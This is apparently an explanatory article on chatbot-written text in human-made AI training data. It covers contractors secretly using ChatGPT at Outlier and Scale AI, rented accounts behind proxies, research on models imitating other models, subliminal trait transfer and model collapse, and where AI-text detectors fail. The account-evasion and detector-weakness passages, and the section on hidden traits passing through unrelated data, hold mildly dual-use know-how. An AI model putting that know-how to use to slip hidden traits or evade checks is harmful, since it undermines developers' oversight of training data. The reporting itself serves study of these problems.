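Bob secretly used AI for training tasks at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and was later promoted to a role that included catching others who did the same, partly by checking screenshots of their desktops. Bob said management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning". A vendor's written policy is therefore a poor guide to what its data contains. If managers tolerated chatbots for a few months, the data from those months probably contains more model-written text than the rest, and a customer who knew only the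 official rule would have no reason to treat it differently.

In *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!*, a 2025 article for De Groene Amsterdammer, the Dutch journalist Jeroen van Bergeijk describes working undercover at Outlier. He reports that many trainers used ChatGPT, even though the company repeatedly warned that it would remove them immediately for doing so. He tried it a few times himself and wasn't caught. This is weak evidence about Outlier's detection, because even if the company caught 30 percent of such cases, someone who tried three times would escape about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

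Outlier gave trainers a reason to hurry by paying $30 an hour for the first 20 minutes of a task and half that afterwards. If the lower rate applied only to the extra time, a 30-minute task averaged $25 an hour. Van Bergeijk, who needed more than 20 minutes to do the work properly, rushed it and often chose the easiest solution.

The work was mainly inventing requests in Dutch and judging which of two answers was better. Nieman Lab similarly describes Outlier's workers as labelling data, drafting test requests and grading answers. Some of van Bergeijk's requests asked the model to summarise a text of about 400 words, which the trainer had to supply. Colleagues recommended newspaper articles and book passages, and van Bergeijk pasted in parts of his own published work without ever receiving a warning. So copying was an accepted part of the job, although the copied text went into the request,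 not the answer.

Van Bergeijk also corrected the model's Dutch, with instructions to change only what was strictly necessary. If a developer uses an answer corrected this way as a demonstration, the demonstration is mostly model-written even though nobody broke a rule.

### Spam at Scale AI

Internal documents provide stronger evidence about Scale AI, Outlier's parent company. Sam Blum obtained them for a 2025 report in Inc. magazine. The report found that unqualified contractors had flooded the company's work on Google's Gemini with poor submissions. Frank Landymore describes the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

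Scale was supposed to staff the programme, called "Bulba Experts", with specialists in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, meaning gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". So much of the text was AI-generated that supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. A former manager who approved submissions said that nobody verified contributors' degrees and that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some whom Scale removed came back by disguising their location.

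Scale's staff wrote these documents to deal with a problem at work, so they are better evidence than the recollections of anonymous workers. They show that model-written text reached a major vendor in quantities that worried its managers. But the published details do not separate chatbot text from gibberish and mistakes, and "thought processes" could mean either worked solutions, which a model might learn to imitate, or the explanations contractors write to justify a rating.

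A spokesperson for Scale called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This claim is about the data Scale delivered, so a large amount of the submitted work could still have been spam. The safeguards may also have caught gibberish more reliably than chatbot answers, because a reviewer can reject gibberish at a glance but needs longer to recognise a fluent chatbot answer. If so, chatbot answers would make up a larger share of the remaining spam than of the original spam.

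### Bought and rented accounts

Some people do training work through other people's accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in such accounts, mostly for Outlier but also for other companies, including Prolific. The market exists because Outlier pays according to local wages, so someone in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian or Italian account. Sellers use residential proxies, services that make a connection appear to come from a home in the account's country.

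AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a seller in a chat group of about 1,000 members. The seller claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work. The seller started to open an Outlier account in the reporters' assumed name, but the reporters stopped when the platform asked for a photo of an identity document, so they did not test that check. In a second experiment, they advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40 percent of its earnings. Six people in Kenya responded, and one already had an arrangement with a Canadian account owner who paid 50 percent.

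Most of the evidence is statements by people advertising illicit services, though some sent screenshots of accounts they had used. One seller was a scammer who offered an account for $70, then demanded another $30 and another $50, and never handed over the password. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. A worker in Germany said the company had begun to ban many more people.

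The trade in accounts makes dismissal less of a threat, although AlgorithmWatch did not investigate chatbot use. Suppose someone can replace a banned account for $100 and earn $35 an hour with the new one. If a chatbot frees an hour for other paid tasks, using it raises their average earnings as long as the chance of being caught is below 35 percent. For the specialist in the earlier example, who would lose $10,000 of future work, the limit was below 2 percent.

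For the 2023 feature *AI Is a Lot of Work*, which *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes, Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator who stopped following the rules after an unexplained suspension. The annotator ran several accounts in different countries, used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes, and received high marks for quality. At the time of the interview, the annotator was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

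As on Mechanical Turk, the number of accounts may not match the number of people. One Kenyan organiser told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts used by a single team. Outlier might otherwise have treated the team's work as the independent writing of 40 people.

### Why there is no published rate

Researchers could study Prolific because they could commission tasks there and ask workers for their records. They have no such access to vendors' projects. Outlier required van Bergeijk to sign a confidentiality agreement and prohibited discussing the work even with a partner. A manager also refused to say whose chatbot the trainers were working on. Even people who write demonstrations may not know who will use them. Managers on the Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote requests and ideal responses called the buyer only "the client", according to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers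 and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which summarises Dzieza's 2026 feature.

Vendors and developers could find out more, but they have little reason to publish what they find. A vendor that sells the work of human experts would have trouble explaining to customers why a chatbot wrote, say, 10 percent of it. A developer would be showing competitors details of its training data and a possible weakness in its product.

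Vendors may not know the rate of chatbot use either, because they can count only the people they catch. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 contractors removes 300 in a year, and all 300 had used a chatbot. If the vendor catches 90 percent of chatbot users, there were about 333, or 3.3 percent of its contractors. If it catches 10 percent, there were 3,000, or 30 percent. A vendor can therefore learn little about the rate from dismissals unless it can also estimate the share of users it misses.

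To estimate how many submissions are written with a chatbot, a vendor could ask trusted staff to write some answers by hand and others with a chatbot, mix them in with ordinary submissions, and see which ones reviewers flag. This would give the detection rate and the false positive rate, as long as the staff tried as hard to avoid detection as contractors who hide their chatbot use. The vendor would also have to apply the same review to a random sample of all submissions, not just suspicious ones. If around 10 percent of submissions were written with a chatbot and reviewers made no mistakes, a random sample of 900 would measure the rate to within about two percentage points. Correcting for mistakes would require a larger sample. Some vendors already have screenshots or other records of how their contractors work, which would help settle doubtful cases.

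As in the crowdworker studies, a published figure would depend on whether light corrections by a chatbot counted as chatbot use. The vendor would also have to report demonstrations separately from ratings and reviews, and say how much of the model-written text came from the workers who used chatbots most.

The share of demonstrations written by chatbots also changes between submission and training. Suppose contractors submit 1,000 demonstrations, of which chatbots wrote 200. If the vendor's checks remove 70 percent of the chatbot answers and 5 percent of the human ones, 60 chatbot answers and 760 human ones remain, and the chatbot share falls from 20 percent to 7.3 percent. The developer may then change the share again by filtering the data further or using some examples more often than others.

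Outsiders would therefore need figures from both companies to learn how much model-written text a chatbot was trained on. The vendor would have to report the rate of such text among submissions and among the demonstrations it delivered, and the developer would have to report the rate among those it used. An independent auditor could check samples at each stage and publish only the counts and error rates, without revealing the demonstrations or the writers' names.

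## What a model learns from demonstrations another model wrote

A developer who buys several hundred demonstrations, a few dozen of them written by a chatbot, trains on them all in the same way. The effect on the model depends on how the chatbot's answers differ from the ones people would have written. The evidence comes from research tasks on crowdsourcing platforms and from open models that researchers deliberately trained on model-written text. None of it comes from tests on vendors' data.

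### How chatbot answers differ from people's

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that, in the Prolific summarising study, summaries the classifier labelled model-written kept 40.1 percent of the keywords that carried an abstract's essential information, compared with 31.2 percent for summaries labelled human. Earlier work had found that this measure of informativeness agreed closely with people's ratings of quality. But the summaries labelled model-written were also much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6 percent compared with 27.1 percent. The classifier may account for some of that gap, because it is most likely to flag a text that resembles other chatbot texts.

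Xu and Malkin found a similar combination in their survey about drones. When asked how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected chatbot users mentioned a median of four themes and other participants mentioned one. Yet the suspected users' answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 (identical answers would score 1). They also named similar people when asked whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Part of the difference may again come from the platforms rather than the chatbots.

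In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared texts that are closer to demonstrations than survey answers are. They had 12 language models answer the same requests as Dolly's human writers. The models' answers were about three times as long on average. On a scale of lexical diversity, where 100 would mean that answers share no wording, people scored 89 and the models about 80. The difference in diversity of meaning was much smaller, perhaps because most of the questions had a limited range of sensible answers.

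Human-written examples can be less varied than model-written ones, especially when the writers save effort. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, compared the two in eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, 20.3 percent of the human-written claims were duplicates, compared with 5.5 percent of the model-written ones. People who wrote questions about a passage also tended to ask about its beginning, whereas the model drew on more of the text. Chatbot answers may therefore increase variety when people would otherwise have reused a template, though they may reduce it when people would have written carefully.

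### Style, refusals and self-descriptions

A model picks up another model's style quickly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and an older model on ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. The table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's before and after LLaMA was trained on 150 million tokens. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same question, which gives a rough upper limit for imitation.

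| Measure | LLaMA before | LLaMA after | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Only 20 million tokens were enough to raise the share of answers with an authoritative tone to 99 percent.

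Newer models copy formatting just as closely. For *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025), Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned the same Llama base model on answers from either Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.3, then counted the formatting in each model's replies to 80 test messages. Qwen used bold type 741 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 used it 406 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 331 times. Headings and bulleted lists showed much the same pattern.

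Refusals that a model picks up from a chatbot matter more to a buyer than extra bold type. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT data, because the models learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. This saves work for a developer who wants the same policy. But if a developer wants a different policy, such as answering medical questions that ChatGPT would turn away, the model may learn a mix of the two.

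The same mechanism can make a model misdescribe itself if writers paste in a chatbot's remarks about itself, like those that OpenAssistant's phrase search looked for. A small number of these remarks may be enough, since few demonstrations cover the subject. Suppose 20 of 10,000 demonstrations answer a question about who made the assistant, and 5 of those 20 name the wrong company. Those 5 are 0.05 percent of the data, but a model that fits the data perfectly would name the wrong company a quarter of the time when asked who made it.

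### Mistakes and missing knowledge

Crowdworkers who compared the imitation models with ChatGPT rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but almost everything it said about the method was wrong.

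Training on ChatGPT's answers helped much more when the questions resembled the test. The same LLaMA model scored 27 after training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow ability this way is feasible, but that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous amount of data or a better base model.

These results are from 2023, when open base models were much weaker than ChatGPT. A stronger base model has less knowledge to gain from a writer's chatbot and should be less likely to produce polished answers that lack substance. But even in 2025, Feuer and Hegde found that style passes from one model to another more readily than ability. They compared Qwen and Llama 3.3 on six benchmarks, and also compared the models trained on each one's answers. The better source produced the better imitator only half the time, as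 expected by chance. According to the paper, a model learns clarity, tone and thoroughness from general conversations, but learns mathematics and factual knowledge only from data selected for the purpose.

OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman has argued that such training can even encourage a model to make things up. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*, he argues that a demonstration teaches a model to state an answer it already knows, but if the model doesn't know the answer, it may learn to reply confidently whether it knows or not. The fall in LLaMA's score is consistent with this, but Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between chatty training data and a test whose answers should be short.

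Schulman's argument also applies to human experts, who know things that the model does not. Chatbot answers add a different risk, because many writers may submit the same mistake. Suppose 10 writers explain how to iron wax out of polyester, and 4 give the wrong heat setting. If they made their mistakes independently, they probably chose different settings, and a model sampled near zero temperature gives the one the other 6 agree on. If 6 of the 10 instead pasted the same wrong answer from a chatbot, that answer is the most common one, and the model learns it. A reviewer who checks an answer by comparing it with the others would also be misled.

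### Loss of variety

Schaffelder and Gatt tested how the source of the training answers affects the variety of a model's writing. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 on Dolly's human answers, on its own answers to the same requests, or on a mixture of answers from four small models, including itself. They then measured the original Llama's perplexity on each new model's output. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

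The original Llama's answers had an average perplexity of 1.30. The average was 1.26 after the model trained on more of its own answers, 1.38 after it trained on the mixture, and 2.68 after it trained on human answers. So the human demonstrations widened the range of the model's writing far more than the others did. Some of that added range may not have been very useful, since perplexity also rises when a model writes clumsily or makes odd mistakes.

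The mixture also made the model better at predicting unseen human text. This suggests that a dataset loses less variety if its writers use several chatbots than if they all use the buyer's own model. But chatbots are poor substitutes for different people. Feuer and Hegde compared answers from more than 50 models and found them unusually similar. Mixing answers from several models gave no benefit on their benchmarks, but these mostly score one answer at a time, so a model could lose a lot of variety without scoring lower.

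A developer might overlook a moderate number of chatbot answers by looking only at how similar the demonstrations are on average. Take the similarity scores from the drone survey, and suppose that chatbots wrote 20 percent of the answers. Only 4 percent of all possible pairs then consist of two chatbot answers (0.2 × 0.2). If every other pair is as similar as two human answers, the average rises from 0.347 to just 0.355:

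$$0.04 \times 0.535 + 0.96 \times 0.347 \approx 0.355$$

A model trained on this data would still write like the chatbot about 20 percent of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature could make the chatbot's shared habits more common, as it does with a stock opening.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, which suggests that chatbot answers can affect a model trained on them through more than their visible content. Even a careful reader might therefore miss something that could cause trouble. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and tests how robust the effect is.

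Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They deleted every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. Although this data never mentioned animals, the student sometimes became much more likely to name the cat as its favourite. They found this only when teacher and student came from the same base model. One explanation is that a small change in the teacher's preferences also shifts its probabilities for unrelated tokens, so a student with the same internal structure acquires the preference when it learns to match the numbers.

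Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the training method. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. The best add-on size varied from animal to animal, and the effect weakened when the add-on was much smaller or larger.

How strongly the student picked up the teacher's preference also depended on the instructions that came before each conversation. In one experiment, a student trained on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its replies about favourites when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. With no opening instruction, the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the 8.9 percent before training.

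Hidden traits are probably a minor risk for most buyers. The chatbot a writer uses is usually built on a different base model from the one being trained, and the experiments used only data from a teacher model with an artificially strong preference. The exception would be when a contractor on an OpenAI project uses ChatGPT, since OpenAI might train a closely related model on the text. Even then, the visible habits in the text seem more likely to cause trouble than a hidden signal.

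### Model collapse

A more familiar worry is that models trained on other models' writing will get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Each model trains on the previous model's output, and errors accumulate. The models first lose rare kinds of text, and later their output may barely resemble the original data.

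Chance alone can start this process. If one in 1,000 people would answer a question a certain way, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no such answer (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model that learns only from this sample has no example to copy, and neither does any later model that learns only from its output. Imperfect training adds further errors, as does any sampling method that favours likely text.

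To test this in language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models became worse at predicting real articles and sometimes produced passages that the first model would never have written. When each new dataset included a random 10 percent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

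*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training on new model-written data alone with training on it alongside all earlier data. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, successive models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that models trained on the accumulated stories stayed close to the starting data, which was not human writing.

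For a much simpler kind of model, linear regression, the researchers proved why keeping the data helps. After *n* generations of replacement, the expected error on new data is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n$$

where *T* is the number of examples in each generation, *d* the number of input variables and σ² the amount of random noise. The error grows by the same amount every time. If the data accumulates instead, the error is

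$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When batches accumulate, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² of the first model's squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if each batch replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times. If the developer discards the original data but generates more text each time, the error still keeps growing, though more slowly.

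A set of demonstrations that includes some chatbot answers is much closer to the mixed case than to full replacement, because most of its text is still human. The match isn't exact, because the buyer pays for a fixed number of answers, so each chatbot answer replaces a human one. There may also be no feedback loop, because the writer's chatbot usually does not learn from the buyer's model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and shows that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable.

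A loop could form if developers bought new demonstrations every year, discarded the old ones, and received some answers from chatbots that had learned from the previous year's set. Let *q* be how often people give some unusual kind of answer, *m* the share of demonstrations that chatbots write, and *r* the fraction of unusual answers that survive when a chatbot imitates its training data. The share of unusual answers in the data then changes from one year to the next according to

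$$x_{n+1} = (1-m)\,q + m\,r\,x_n$$

and settles at

$$x = \frac{(1-m)\,q}{1-m\,r}$$

Suppose that people give such answers 10 percent of the time, and that chatbots give them half as often as the demonstrations they were trained on. If chatbots write 20 percent of each year's demonstrations, the share containing such answers eventually settles at 8.9 percent. If they write 90 percent, it settles at 1.8 percent, and if they write all of them, it falls to zero. This calculation ignores chance losses and everything else chatbots learn from, but it shows why fresh human text each year stops the decline.

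The example also helps explain why papers on model collapse seem to contradict one another. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says that adding synthetic data to the original data consistently avoids collapse. A fall from 10 to 8.9 percent is a collapse if the word means any lasting loss, but not if it means error that grows without limit. *Position* (2025), a paper about this confusion, counts eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of them incompatible.

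According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of human data do not stop a model's decline, and the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. But that finding concerns training on mostly synthetic text. If chatbots wrote a third of the demonstrations, as in the summarising studies, most would still come from people, so loss of variety would be a more realistic concern than a model that becomes useless.

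### When model-written demonstrations are better

Developers who worry about a few hundred answers pasted from a chatbot often choose to train on millions of model-written ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of this practice to the ease of generating examples for a specific purpose when human work is slow or expensive. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) also said it saves money and time.

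Quality is another reason. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models of the Llama 2 generation were too unreliable for this work, but within one or two years models had become "far superior to humans for generating answers". Training on large, mostly synthetic sets gives good results. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model, its average score on 14 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with Tulu 3 and to 51.4 with SmolTalk. Only a direct comparison would show how human answers to the same requests would have done.

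*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) includes such comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model on the same problems with either the human-written reference solutions that came with each dataset or solutions from GPT-4 or Claude. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version then solved.

| Test | Trained on reference solutions | Trained on GPT-4's | Trained on Claude's |
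|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| Algebra | 20.1 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
| Geometry | 11.0 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 67.2 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 |

Training on the model-written solutions gave better scores on almost every test, and much better scores in mathematics. Wording seems to explain part of the difference. Training on reference solutions that a model had only reworded raised the school mathematics score from 44.0 to 51.1, more than a third of the gain from GPT-4's own solutions. Text that resembles a model's own writing may be easier for it to learn from, and GPT-4 may also spell out steps that a person would skip. On the programming test, however, rewording lowered the score to 32.3.

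Schaffelder and Gatt also found a disadvantage to training on human answers. They asked their fine-tuned models harmful questions to see whether training had weakened the models' safeguards. Training on either human or synthetic answers could weaken them, but the models trained on Dolly's human answers tended to write lower-quality responses than those trained on synthetic ones. That might be an advantage for safety, since a poor answer to a harmful question is less useful. But it also suggests that short, uneven human demonstrations can make a capable model write less well, which would matter to an ordinary buyer.

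Ashok and May reached the opposite conclusion for their fact-checking and question-answering tasks. They kept the size of each training set constant and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones, mostly from GPT-3.5. Performance hardly changed on most datasets until 90 percent of the examples were synthetic, then fell sharply as the last 10 percent were replaced. Putting 125 human examples into a synthetic set of 5,000 reliably improved the results.

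The value of those human examples varied widely between datasets. On WANLI, it took more than 17,000 additional synthetic examples to match the gain from 200 human ones, or about 85 per human example. On FEVER, the median estimate was 237, or just over one per human example. People wrote the test examples, which could have favoured models that had learned the writers' habits. But human data still had an advantage when the researchers trained models on some datasets and tested them on another.

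These were short answers about a given text, so the figures cannot be applied directly to chatbot demonstrations, but the overall pattern suggests what to expect. If 20 or 30 percent of a dataset comes from a good chatbot, performance may hardly suffer, and for mathematics it may improve. The loss should be larger where the data is meant to capture people's judgments or experiences. *Beyond the Black Box* cites research in which synthetic data came closest to real data for sorting news and fell much further behind for detecting humour or sarcasm.

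### What the buyer loses when nobody discloses the source

Even if chatbot answers are often good, a buyer has reasons to care who wrote them, and the most obvious is the price. Suppose a developer pays $60 each for 1,000 demonstrations and chatbots wrote 200 of them. The developer has spent $12,000 on text it could have generated for a few dollars, and has effectively paid $75 for each of the 800 human answers.

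The developer also cannot choose which chatbot a writer uses. A writer picks one because it is free or familiar, and has no reason to know which would suit the developer's model. The choice can affect how well the trained model performs. Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned the same Llama base model on answers to 250,000 conversations, changing only which model wrote the answers. The version trained on Qwen 2.5's answers won 41.0 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the version trained on answers from Command R+, the largest of the source models, won 13.4 percent.

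A developer that knowingly uses synthetic answers can generate ten answers to each request and keep the best, check the results with a program, or remove answers that repeat each other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers avoid collapse through precautions like these, along with varied source models and some human data. When chatbot answers are submitted as people's own work, the developer doesn't know which ones need these precautions and overestimates how much human data it has.

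Mistaking chatbot answers for human ones matters most when the human share is small. Suppose a developer has 4,875 synthetic examples and buys 125 human ones, the mixture that worked for Ashok and May. If chatbots wrote a third of the 125, only about 83 are human. A developer who bought 5,000 human answers could lose the same share and still have more than 3,300. As developers use more synthetic data, they buy human answers mainly for what their models lack, and pasted chatbot answers are least useful for that purpose.

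Some demonstrations have value only if a person wrote them. The researchers who collected the original medical summaries were studying how information gets lost when people summarise, so chatbot summaries would have ruined the study, even if they were better. A developer may want to know how a nurse would explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient, or which shortcut an experienced accountant takes. A chatbot can write a plausible version of either, but the developer wouldn't learn from it what nurses or accountants do.

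Not every use of a chatbot is harmful. A chemist might have a chatbot draft an explanation, then correct two mistakes and add a warning from experience, producing a better demonstration than either could alone. The buyer still gets expert knowledge, and mainly loses the ability to tell which parts came from the chemist. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* cautions against equating chatbot use with cheating.

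Knowing whether the writers used a chatbot also helps with later decisions. Suppose a developer compares its model's answers with those of its paid writers, as Meta did before it stopped collecting demonstrations, and finds them equally good. If the writers worked alone, the developer might reasonably stop buying their answers. But if many of them used a chatbot, it has largely compared its model with another model, and still doesn't know whether people could do better.

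## Detecting model-written submissions

A developer can try to identify chatbot-written demonstrations by examining the text, checking how the writer entered it, or asking the writer. Nobody has published error rates for these methods on demonstrations bought from a data vendor. Researchers have tested them on crowdworkers' summaries and survey answers, and on public texts such as essays, reviews and academic abstracts.

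### Narrow and general text detectors

A text detector scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors calculate the score from a language model's probabilities for each word, because chatbots tend to produce predictable text. Others are classifiers trained on human-written and model-written examples. With a stricter threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more chatbot text.

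Veselovsky and colleagues' 2023 classifier was right 97 to 99 percent of the time, largely because it only had to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of 16 medical abstracts. The keystroke log recorded workers often copying the task instructions, so many probably gave ChatGPT the same prompt the researchers had used for their training examples. ChatGPT's summaries were also so alike that a small model could learn what they had in common. General detectors had to handle any topic and kind of text, and OpenAI's recognised only 26 percent of model-written texts at the time.

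A narrow classifier can fail badly on other kinds of text. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on Czech publications, mostly news and magazines, and on GPT-4o's imitations of them. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written texts similar to its training data, but 80 percent of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. It also missed 27 percent of texts by a Llama model, compared with less than 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

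A developer could train a classifier specifically for its demonstrations, since it has the requests and can have several chatbots answer each one. It would also need answers that people certainly wrote without a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues had some from a 2019 study, but a developer that began buying demonstrations after 2022 may have none.

### Current detectors on long and short texts

Commercial detectors now make few mistakes on long texts. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words that people wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. No detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages that recent models wrote from a short prompt, but the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent when the models imitated a particular author's style.

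*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested earlier versions of the same three detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and matching passages from four models. None wrongly flagged more than 2.4 percent of the human passages in any genre, whereas an older open detector flagged 31 to 78 percent. The researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same passages, so the error rates would probably be somewhat higher on new text.

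Many demonstrations are much shorter than 500 words. The human-written answers in Dolly, for example, averaged 91 tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why short texts are a problem for detectors that average a score over all the tokens. An average over 50 tokens varies more by chance than an average over 200, so more human-written texts cross the threshold by accident. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of α at *n₀* tokens, the rate at *n* tokens is

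$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is the value it exceeds with probability α. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts at 200 tokens therefore flags 12 percent at 50 tokens.

The formula assumes that human-written texts have the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars, a public detector that compares the probabilities from two language models. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of human texts at 200 tokens, it flagged 29 percent at 10 tokens. A simpler detector, which uses one model's probabilities, gave human texts lower scores as they got shorter. At 10 tokens it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human texts, but it caught less than 4 percent of model-written ones, even after Janga and Zhan adjusted its threshold.

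Setting a separate threshold for each length controls false positives but does not make the detector better at finding chatbot text. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the best result in the study came from Binoculars, which detected 59 percent of chatbot text at 200 tokens. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) similarly reports that every detector tested got worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50.

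Commercial detectors seem to handle short texts better. On product reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 2 percent of the human reviews and missed at most 1.5 percent of the reviews written by any one model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3 percent and missed between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model. These rates are rough because the study included only about 160 human passages this short across all genres.

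### Edited text and non-native writers

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a person's text that a chatbot has edited depends on whether the rules allow such editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main problem with using detectors to judge students. They had a Gemini model improve the prose of published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged 97 percent and GPTZero flagged 84 percent.

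The detectors pick up a model's wording but cannot show whose ideas a text contains. The flags on improved abstracts are correct if a vendor forbids chatbot rewriting, but they are false accusations if it lets experts, such as chemists, use a chatbot to polish their explanations. GPTZero and Pangram can also label a text as mixed, but this label is less reliable. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both had very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted as a flag, and higher rates when "mixed" counted too.

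Detectors can also mistake a limited vocabulary for a chatbot's predictable wording. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1 percent of the Americans'. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT had simplified their vocabulary. This supports the vocabulary explanation, although the detectors may also have picked up other traces of ChatGPT's editing.

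This bias does not appear in every language or detector. Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native speakers wrote less predictable Czech than native speakers, apparently because their grammatical mistakes outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. They also tested three types of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of them.

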